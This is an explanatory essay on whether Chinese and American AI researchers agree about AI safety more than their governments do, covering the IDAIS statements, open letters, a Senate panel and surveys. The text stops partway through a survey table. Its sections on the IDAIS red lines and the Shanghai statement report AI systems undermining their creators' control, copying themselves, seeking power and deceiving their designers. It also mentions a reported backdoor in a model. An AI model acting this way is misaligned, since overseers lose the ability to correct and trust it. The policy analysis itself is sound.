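# Agreement on AI safety among Chinese and American researchers, compared with agreement between and with their governments

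## What does it mean to say that researchers agree more than their governments do?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop a system. Chinese official usage is broader and also includes online content and social stability. China and the United States are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so much writing on international AI policy focuses on what the two countries can agree about. A recurring claim is that their AI scientists agree about the dangers of advanced AI more than their governments do, and that politics keeps them from acting on that agreement.

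Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, stated this view plainly in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026). Xiao noted that experts from both countries already discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse in private meetings, and concluded that the "principal obstacles are therefore less technical than political". That conclusion covers only misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, where Xiao sees the best chance of early cooperation. For malfunctions of frontier systems, Xiao proposes a joint technical working group on matters such as testing and incident reporting, which suggests that plenty of technical work remains there. The private discussions of misuse also don't necessarily mean that the experts agree about it.

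Other versions of the claim rest on different evidence. Xiao wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026) that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns" whatever their political differences, citing personal observation. China Focus argued in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* that joint research on AI governance survived the political freeze and even intensified, while the two governments coordinated on neither regulation nor enforcement. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, described official talks that had largely stalled while think tanks, experts and companies kept meeting. The last two accounts are evidence of continued contact rather than agreement.

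If the two governments cooperate less than the scientists would like, it does not follow that they see the danger differently, because distrust can stop a deal even between parties who agree. Xiao's September article describes the governments as converging on safety: the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and in July Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to the subject. Distrust grew over the same months, as Washington widened export controls and floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in an American model. A paper from Xiao's own institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the "trust deficit" the core constraint on cooperation.

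### Three comparisons

The claim involves three comparisons, between Chinese and American researchers, between Beijing and Washington, and between each research community and its own government. Each needs its own evidence. People tend to overlook the third, but the claim depends on it. If scientists in both countries hold one view and the two governments hold opposed views, at least one group of scientists must disagree with its own government. A joint statement by scientists and a quarrel between presidents are not enough to show which group does.

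| Possible situation | Researchers with researchers | Government with government | Each community with its own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual claim | Agree | Disagree | At least one community disagrees |
| A one-sided form of it | Agree | Disagree | Agree in China, disagree in the United States |
| Experts follow their states | Disagree | Disagree | Agree in both countries |
| The governments strike a deal that experts find too weak | Agree | Agree | Disagree in both countries |

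If the gap between researchers and their government existed in only one country, "politics" would mean something different in the claim. The obstacle would lie mainly between American scientists and Washington or, as is equally possible in principle, between Chinese scientists and Beijing. Agreement also comes in degrees and varies by subject. Two governments can both want to keep AI tools away from terrorists and still fight over advanced chips.

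### Who counts as a researcher

"Researchers" here covers at least three groups. The first is academic computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Andrew Yao at Tsinghua, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The second is scientists who run or work for AI companies. Xiao cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai on the Chinese side, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, on the other. The third is policy scholars who inform governments, such as Xiao himself and Xue Lan, who is dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, according to the newsletter Pekingnology.

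The best-known joint statements have signatories from a mix of these groups. The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), five meetings of Chinese and Western scientists between 2023 and 2026. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists among the signatories Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

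The answer depends on who counts as a researcher. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, describes a split in the profession between the founding scientists, who fear the technology most, and the people who scale it up and deploy it for profit. If that is right, a sample of eminent professors will overstate agreement in the field as a whole. Including policy scholars creates a different problem, most of all in China, because the comparison between researchers then partly measures how far apart the governments are. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts. Their example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental body that receives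 central and municipal government funding and also builds frontier models. The academy was a partner in the second IDAIS meeting, according to the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

### Sharing a worry, sharing a rule, acting together

Two people share a concern when they worry about the same outcome. They share a norm of conduct when they accept the same rule about what nobody should do. In AI safety, such a rule is usually called a red line, meaning a behaviour or capability that signatories say no AI system should have. Acting together also requires each side to commit staff, money or information and, for more serious undertakings, to let the other side check its compliance.

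The week of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen included examples of concern without a common rule, a shared norm, and a plan for joint action. President Trump told fellow leaders that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but in the same speech he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed on a norm that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments had also agreed in September to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, which will be joint action once officials use it.

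A fair test of whether researchers agree more than their governments do has to compare worries with worries and rules with rules. Many loose arguments on this subject instead compare scientists' concerns with states' actions, which almost guarantees that governments will seem to agree less. A professor can easily sign a warning, but only a state can accept inspections or give up a weapon.

### Official and unofficial talks

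Diplomats classify such talks by who attends. Track I talks are between governments, such as the official AI meeting of May 2024. Track II talks involve only private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. The IDAIS meetings are Track II, as is the dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run since 2019 (mentioned in Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*).

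Track II participants may have links to their governments, but they speak for themselves. Guest and colleagues warned that Chinese participants' closer government ties may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret their words. They added that the Cold War meetings of Soviet and Western scientists had the same imbalance. A Chinese signature on a joint text may therefore carry more official weight than an American one but be weaker evidence of an independent scientific view.

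### Epistemic communities and the Pugwash model

Political scientists have a name for networks of experts who influence policy across borders. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in some field. Its members share four things:

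- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging whether a piece of knowledge is valid
- a common policy project

Shared worry about AI meets only part of that definition. Two scientists may both fear that humans will lose control of AI but disagree about what would cause it, or about which experiment would settle the question.

In Haas's account, leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem do not know where their country's interest lies, so they ask specialists. The specialists frame the problem and propose policies, and some of them gain posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views become established. One government may then persuade others. Haas wrote that the effect of such networks stays "conditioned and bounded" by international and national realities, and he did not think that expertise overrides power.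 One case in the volume, on economic planning after the Second World War, indicated that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict, which AI in 2026 is not.

Nuclear arms control is the example closest to AI safety, but it does not quite fit the pattern of scientists agreeing across a border and then persuading their governments. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, to a national group of American strategists and scientists, made up of factions with common rivals. They worked out the theory of arms control, Washington adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. On Adler's account, the decisive agreement was between American experts and their own government. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities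 Twenty Years Later*, criticised later research for focusing too narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases, which is a reason to be careful about applying any one case to AI.

Organisers of AI dialogues mostly take the Pugwash conferences as their model. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet over the nuclear danger, and in 1957 a group of 22 from ten countries did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Slaughter and Chehadé called for a similar gathering on AI in *AI's Pugwash Moment*. Writing in Noema, Gardels presents IDAIS as an exchange in the same spirit and credits Pugwash with influence on several treaties, including the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty. He is not an independent source, since Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third IDAIS meeting.

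The historical record supports a more modest view. British Pugwash (2025) recounts that American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 meeting came up with "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely, and says that the meeting influenced the 1963 treaty. But that treaty did not cover underground tests, which are the ones seismic instruments are meant to detect. The scientists initially disagreed about missile defence. At the 1964 conference in India, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that his country should have such defences. The Nobel Prize website's page *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* refers to "useful background roles". The case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* doubts that the discussions were necessary for the ABM Treaty, though they may have made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose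 broad limits.

Historians have trouble determining how much the Pugwash conferences influenced governments. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant papers remain classified and that informal work behind the scenes is hard to assess. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion around states and may also have influenced state policy directly. They also record the charge that scientists who campaigned for arms control unknowingly served Soviet foreign policy. Disputes over who may attend are not new either. Carola Sachse describes a 1960 news report in which the industrialist Cyrus Eaton said the next conference would move to Moscow because the State Department refused to let Chinese physicists attend.

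### What each kind of evidence can show

A joint statement shows that its signatories accepted one text, but it is weak evidence of what their colleagues think, because participants are not chosen at random. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to pick participants who will engage constructively, for instance because they are "keen to work with others to improve AI safety". Choosing people this way can make a meeting more productive, but it does not produce a representative sample. Surveys also reach people who have signed nothing, though the results depend on who answers and on how the questions read in each language. Counts of papers measure what researchers work on, which funders and employers partly decide.

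Official documents record a government's wording, but two governments can use the same wording while their policies conflict. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of their new AI dialogue in September. The announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all artificial intelligence, where Beijing wrote "AI". The diplomatic record also shows what officials do afterwards and how they describe it at home. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models and, in the same speech, warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

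Looking at the rules on travel, sanctions and conferences helps to show whether researchers are unwilling to cooperate or unable to. Xiao writes that chances for direct contact have become "increasingly limited". Researchers' influence on policymakers is the hardest thing to establish. Haas's contributors looked for it by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and by comparing countries that had active expert communities with countries that did not. Such comparisons are difficult here because there are only two countries and three years of AI diplomacy to study.

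### Main events, 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convene the first IDAIS meeting, which the organisers announce in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).
- 1–2 November 2023: China and the United States both endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
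- March 2024: The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing, proposes red lines for AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold formal talks on AI, the last for more than two years.
- September 2024: The third IDAIS meeting, in Venice, calls AI safety a global public good.
- February 2025: Washington pulls back from the Paris AI summit; in the same week, China Focus notes, Chinese institutions launch a joint AI safety network.
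- 26 July 2025: China issues its Global AI Governance Action Plan, one of the official texts that MIRI cites in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump pays a state visit to China, his first trip there in nine years by the count of Xiao Junyong (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*; he and Xi agree to start official AI talks.
- July 2026: China launches the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.
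- 25 September 2026: The White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, three days after Washington further restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

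## What have Chinese and American scientists signed together?

The five IDAIS statements are the fullest written record of what Chinese and American scientists have agreed about the dangers of AI. The Safe AI Forum supports the series. It is a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Every meeting produced a statement addressed mainly to governments, but the signatories' requests varied considerably, as did the danger they put first.

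### Registration, shutdown and red lines

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the dates as 18 to 20 October 2023. The statement came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, publicised it as a common plan in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

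The full text, IDAIS (2023), is short and ambitious. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They also described nearer dangers: users could easily bypass developers' safety filters, and AI might soon help terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction. They asked governments to:

- register every model above some capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives
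- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents
- make frontier developers submit to independent audits of their security and their models' safety
- define red lines that, once crossed, require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies

The signatories said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They gave no other numbers and did not specify the capability threshold or the red lines.

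Five months later, in Beijing, a larger group drew some lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should have the ability to copy itself, or make itself better, unless humans explicitly approve and help. The ban covers exact copies and also new systems that are at least as capable.
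- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
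- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other four lines.

Some of these lines forbid an ability, and others forbid conduct. A model that could run a damaging cyberattack by itself crosses the line even if it never does so, but a system crosses the line on power seeking only through its actions. The difference matters because testers can look for a forbidden ability before release, whereas forbidden conduct may appear only once a system is in use.

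The line on replication and improvement also leaves a broad exception. It allows a company to use AI to design a more capable successor if its engineers approve and take part in each step. Much of the rest of the list depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which two signatories could interpret quite differently. The group knew that the list was unfinished as a set of rules, and called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a real risk of any system crossing them.

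The Beijing signatories' proposals for enforcement were bolder than their definitions. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and they put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulation met global standards. China and the United States would both have to let outsiders assess their domestic law and accept a trade penalty if it failed. The signatories also repeated the earlier request for a third of research budgets, this time addressing it to both developers and government funders.

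### Proof that the lines hold

The September 2024 meeting in Venice turned to how to verify that developers had stayed within the limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three main proposals.

The signatories suggested agreements on emergency preparedness. National safety authorities would register models, report incidents and prepare contingency plans, and an international body would bring those authorities together. The signatories also set out a "safety assurance framework". Developers would have to submit a safety case before deploying a model that exceeded certain capability thresholds. The signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. A model would come under closer scrutiny at an early-warning threshold, a level of ability that shows it may be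 approaching a red line. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before a developer trained the model further.

The remaining proposal was for research on ways to verify a developer's claims and perhaps, in time, another state's. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They asked governments and philanthropists to pay for the work through international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The earlier statements from Oxford and Beijing had specified one third.

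Futurism commented that the Venice text emphasized remedies but was relatively vague about the exact risks and how they might arise. That is a fair criticism of the text on its own, although the signatories referred back to the Beijing red lines. The text's most political sentence asked states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. American critics of cooperation dispute that the two can be kept separate.

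The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 narrowed the subject to deception and AI systems escaping human control. The signatories stressed that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to the organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the statement gives several examples and case studies of such behaviour. It differed from the earlier agreements because the scientists, who in 2023 had agreed about what future systems might do, now agreed on how to interpret evidence about systems that people were already using.

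The signatories made three recommendations. Governments should require developers to rigorously evaluate safety, to test models by deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and to monitor them before and after release. The international community should set verifiable red lines, with a body to coordinate standards. Researchers should develop systems with safety built in from the start.

### London and the turn to misuse

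The emphasis had changed by the London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, which was about attacks that people carry out with the help of AI. The full statement appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its central forecast is that, on current trajectories, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories thought that some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

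Few of these texts include a dated forecast. This one runs to April 2027, but it will be hard to score because "certain" capabilities could mean any number of techniques. The signatories supported it by claiming that frontier systems could already finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected biology to follow the same pattern more slowly, with AI putting lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts and helping others design more dangerous pathogens.

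The requests made in London are the most practical of the series. On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments to strengthen critical infrastructure and to agree with developers on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted these thresholds written into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises were not enough. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models so that they can repair flaws, and to check the identity of users who want the most dangerous functions. On biology, the signatories called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for oversight graded by danger, as in laboratory biosafety rules. They also wanted developers to remove high-risk biological material from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and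 nobody can recall.

The London text also no longer includes the phrase "red line" or the word "existential", and it mentions loss of control only once, near the end, as one of the risks ahead. It does not propose a new international body or audits of one country by another. Instead, the signatories asked "leading AI jurisdictions" to build their own capacity to evaluate models, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. None of the three statements from 2023 and 2024 names either country.

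The emphasis shifted from existential risk to misuse between July 2025 and April 2026, rather than gradually over the whole series of meetings. The Oxford statement already covered misuse, the Beijing red lines include weapons and cyberattacks, and the Shanghai statement focused more on loss of control than any earlier one. The London signatories presented the risks as a sequence: cyberattacks are already here, biological misuse is next, and both should serve as a warning about autonomous systems that escape control.

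The new subject is also politically convenient, whether or not that influenced the drafters. The Chinese and American governments can both oppose criminal gangs that shut down hospitals without having to accept foreign inspectors. Xiao sees the best chance of early official cooperation in this area. So the London statement, despite its practical detail, is weaker evidence than the Beijing or Venice statements that scientists will agree to things their governments won't.

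### Who signed

The dialogues are less American than their best-known signatories make them look. Hinton, Bengio and Yao are the only Turing Award winners to have signed, and Hinton and Bengio both work in Canada. The table counts signatories by where they worked, using the lists on the IDAIS site for the first four meetings. "Organisers' staff" means people from the Safe AI Forum and from FAR.AI, a research non-profit that has helped with the dialogues. The table counts Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, in Canada for the first two meetings, when she was at the University of Toronto, and in the United States afterwards. The lists give no affiliation for four people. The table puts one of them, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, in China and the other three under "Country unclear".

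| Meeting | China | United States | Canada | Elsewhere | Country unclear | Organisers' staff | Total | Had signed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 11 |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 31 | 16 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 32 | 21 |

The four lists hold 106 signatures from 58 people. Leaving aside the organisers' staff and three people whose country is unclear, 25 signatories, including Fu, count under China and ten under the United States. Even if those three all worked in America, the Chinese group would be nearly twice as large. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page also lists Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley as Venice signatories, and one more organiser for both Oxford and Beijing, which barely changes the balance.

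Some of the ten Americans are not AI scientists. The five Americans who signed in Venice were Russell, Hadfield, the AI researcher Sam Bowman, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and the president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. Bowman, who works at Anthropic, is the only employee of a leading American AI company on any of the four lists. Chinese industry is better represented, with signatures from people at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), ByteDance and StepFun.

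People who had signed before made up just under half of the Beijing list and about two-thirds of the Shanghai list. Six people appear on all four lists: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Hadfield and two organisers. Of these, only Russell was an academic in the United States throughout. The table leaves out London because Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only Yao, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signatories. With London included, Yao, Bengio and Russell have signed all five statements.

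### What a jointly drafted text can prove

Agreeing on a shared text is harder than giving similar speeches, because each person must accept the same wording or refuse to sign. Thirteen signatories from China and three from the United States agreed that market access should depend on an international audit. That text alone shows that scientists from the two countries can agree on something specific. Repeated meetings also show that the core group kept its position through three years of worsening relations between the two states.

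The signed statements can't show how common the position is, since the organisers chose whom to invite and the published lists contain only those who signed. Any claim about "American scientists" is especially weak, because the evidence for the United States is limited to ten people, four of whom signed only once.

Shared wording can also hide disagreement. In Beijing the signatories agreed that developers should demonstrate safety through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees "or mathematical proofs". Zeng Yi signed that text. Two years later, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he told an American audience that a mathematical proof of complete safety may be impossible, citing Gödel's and Turing's work on the limits of proof and computation. That argument is loose, because those results rule out a method that settles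 every case, but particular programs can still have provable properties. Because the Beijing text says "or", people who hope for proofs and people who doubt them can sign the same sentence.

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement don't fully match, although Tsinghua University labels the Chinese an official translation of the English original. In English, non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese, they are actors "without government authorisation". A private hacking company that works with a state's approval could therefore fall within the English definition but outside the Chinese one. The stakes in the English text are trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while in the Chinese they are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Since the Chinese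 text lowers one figure and raises the other, this looks more like careless translation than a negotiated difference. Still, anyone who quotes the statement as evidence of precise agreement should check which version the signatories saw.

### Open letters

With an open letter, one organisation writes the text and others choose whether to sign, so a signature shows approval without any bargaining. The best-known example is the May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). MIRI notes that Zeng signed it, as well as a March 2023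 call to pause large AI experiments.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence goes further than agreeing that extinction would be bad, because its supporters want developers to stop trying to build AI that outperforms humans at practically everything. Zeng has said that he, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark all backed it, and that his own reason was the lack of scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping such a system safe enough (Pekingnology has the transcript). Two well-placed Chinese scholars have thus publicly supported halting work on which American and Chinese companies are both spending heavily.

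Another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, takes up the idea from the Beijing meeting. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation; and the heads of several American advocacy groups. Zeng endorsed this appeal too.

These letters include more Americans than the IDAIS meetings do, but their Chinese signatories are mostly the same people. Zeng, Tang, Xue and Tegmark had all signed IDAIS statements before. Eight of the 14 steering committee members for the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, have also signed IDAIS statements. Five documents signed by one person are evidence that the person holds the view firmly, but treating them as five separate signs of agreement between two research communities would count the same opinion several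 times.

### The panel on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought four researchers together in a public discussion at the US Capitol. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part from the American side. The four signed nothing, but the event is useful because they had to answer questions in their own words, with no drafting committee to smooth over their differences.

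Sanders asked whether Hinton exaggerated when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. All four agreed that such warnings were not overstated, Broadband Breakfast reported, and Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse was probably much higher than 20 per cent. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) called the event a "joint warning" and a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars, which overstates it because only one speaker was from an American institution. Xue's answers, published in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), are about governance and contain no estimate of the odds.

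The four agreed much less about where the danger comes from. Krueger likened superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" and thought companies could build it within five years, according to Responsible Statecraft. Zeng worried at least as much about present systems. He thought they process information without understanding it, that companies encourage the public to believe otherwise, and that this mistaken belief could itself lead to catastrophe. They also disagreed about the long run. Krueger compared humanity's prospects under superintelligence to the way people treat other animals, whereas Zeng thought it could turn out "super altruistic" if humans first learned to behave better. The four are not yet an epistemic community by Haas's definition, which requires shared beliefs about causes as well as shared concern.

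When Sanders asked whether the world had come together to deal with the threat, Xue said that its efforts were fragmented and gave three reasons: people cannot foresee the risks clearly, technology moves faster than governance, and geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design effective mechanisms. Only the last reason fits the usual claim that scientists agree and politicians stand in the way. If Xue is right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not spare governments from having to write rules for risks that even experts can't predict. He proposed "safe zones", areas such as safety standards and emergency protocols where the two countries could work together despite their rivalry.

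Pekingnology collected some of the hostile reactions in Washington. Fox News reported scrutiny of Sanders for "cozying up" to Chinese AI governance officials, a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within weeks, Bessent's government had agreed to official AI talks with China. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026. The speakers announced in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* were Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, with nobody from China.

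## Do researchers who sign nothing hold the same views in both countries?

Surveys and interviews reach some of the thousands of AI researchers who have never signed a joint statement. Only one survey directly compares researchers whose first degrees are from China with those whose first degrees are from the United States. The two groups rated most of AI's dangers about equally but differed sharply over whether to trust the Chinese government. The comparison is small, and very few of the respondents worked in China. The larger surveys are more informative about the gap between scientists who sign warnings and the rest of their profession than about differences between the two countries.

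### How worried the wider profession is

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group with a particular interest in existential risk, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. The questions were nearly identical to those in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger figures.

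At least half of these researchers put the chance at 5 per cent or less, below the 10 to 20 per cent that the speakers on Capitol Hill did not consider exaggerated. But 5 per cent is still a very high chance of humans losing control over the future, and few engineers would accept that risk of collapse in a bridge. These figures combine answers from researchers in every country, so they can't show whether Chinese and American researchers answer differently.

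*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also suggests how much the choice of respondents matters. Before an event at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. According to the paper, the audience's self-selection probably explains part of the difference, along with changes to the wording and answer format and more than two years of progress in AI. People who attend a discussion of a danger tend to rate it highly, and the same is presumably true of people who travel to Beijing or Venice for one.

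For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed people who had written recent AI papers. In June and July 2024 they asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people whose completed questionnaires they analysed, 3,718 answered that question in their own words. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4 per cent were about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems pursue human goals and stay under human direction. More people named malicious use (10.6 per cent), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent).

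These results are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe can still worry most about something more likely. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides the field's uncertainty and diversity. But their own question can understate concern about extinction, because someone who considers it the second most worrying prospect would usually not be counted in the 3.4 per cent.

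Still, these researchers' views differ greatly from the joint statements. The first IDAIS text centred on existential risk, which was the main concern of hardly any of them. The London statement's focus on misuse is closer to the profession's concerns, although "malicious use" in the survey covers far more than cyberattacks and pathogens. One respondent in that category had armed forces and profit-hungry corporations in mind.

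Of the respondents who named a country, about 8 per cent (roughly 300 people) worked in China and 25 per cent in the United States. That would be enough for a useful comparison, but the article does not report the two groups' answers separately. The questionnaire was available only in English, and about 5 per cent of the people invited completed it. Chinese researchers who publish mainly in Chinese had little chance of taking part.

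Specialists gave more alarming answers in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 international experts rated 24 risks. They thought 18 of these had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. But "catastrophe" could mean 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. The headline results cover the panel as a whole, so they are further evidence that experts are concerned, but they don't show how that concern varies by country.

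### Similar worries, different trust

The most useful comparison comes from a 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. Respondents also rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. The table gives average ratings, on scales from 0 to 3, by country of first degree, with the number of answers in brackets.

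| Question | First degree in the United States | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of preventing critical AI system failures | 2.57 (43) | 2.58 (22) |
| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values | 2.19 (31) | 2.53 (23) |
| Importance of preventing AI cyberattacks | 2.34 (38) | 2.17 (23) |
| Importance of treaties on lethal autonomous weapons | 2.41 (38) | 2.57 (25) |
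| Importance of preventing abusive AI surveillance | 2.50 (30) | 2.10 (27) |
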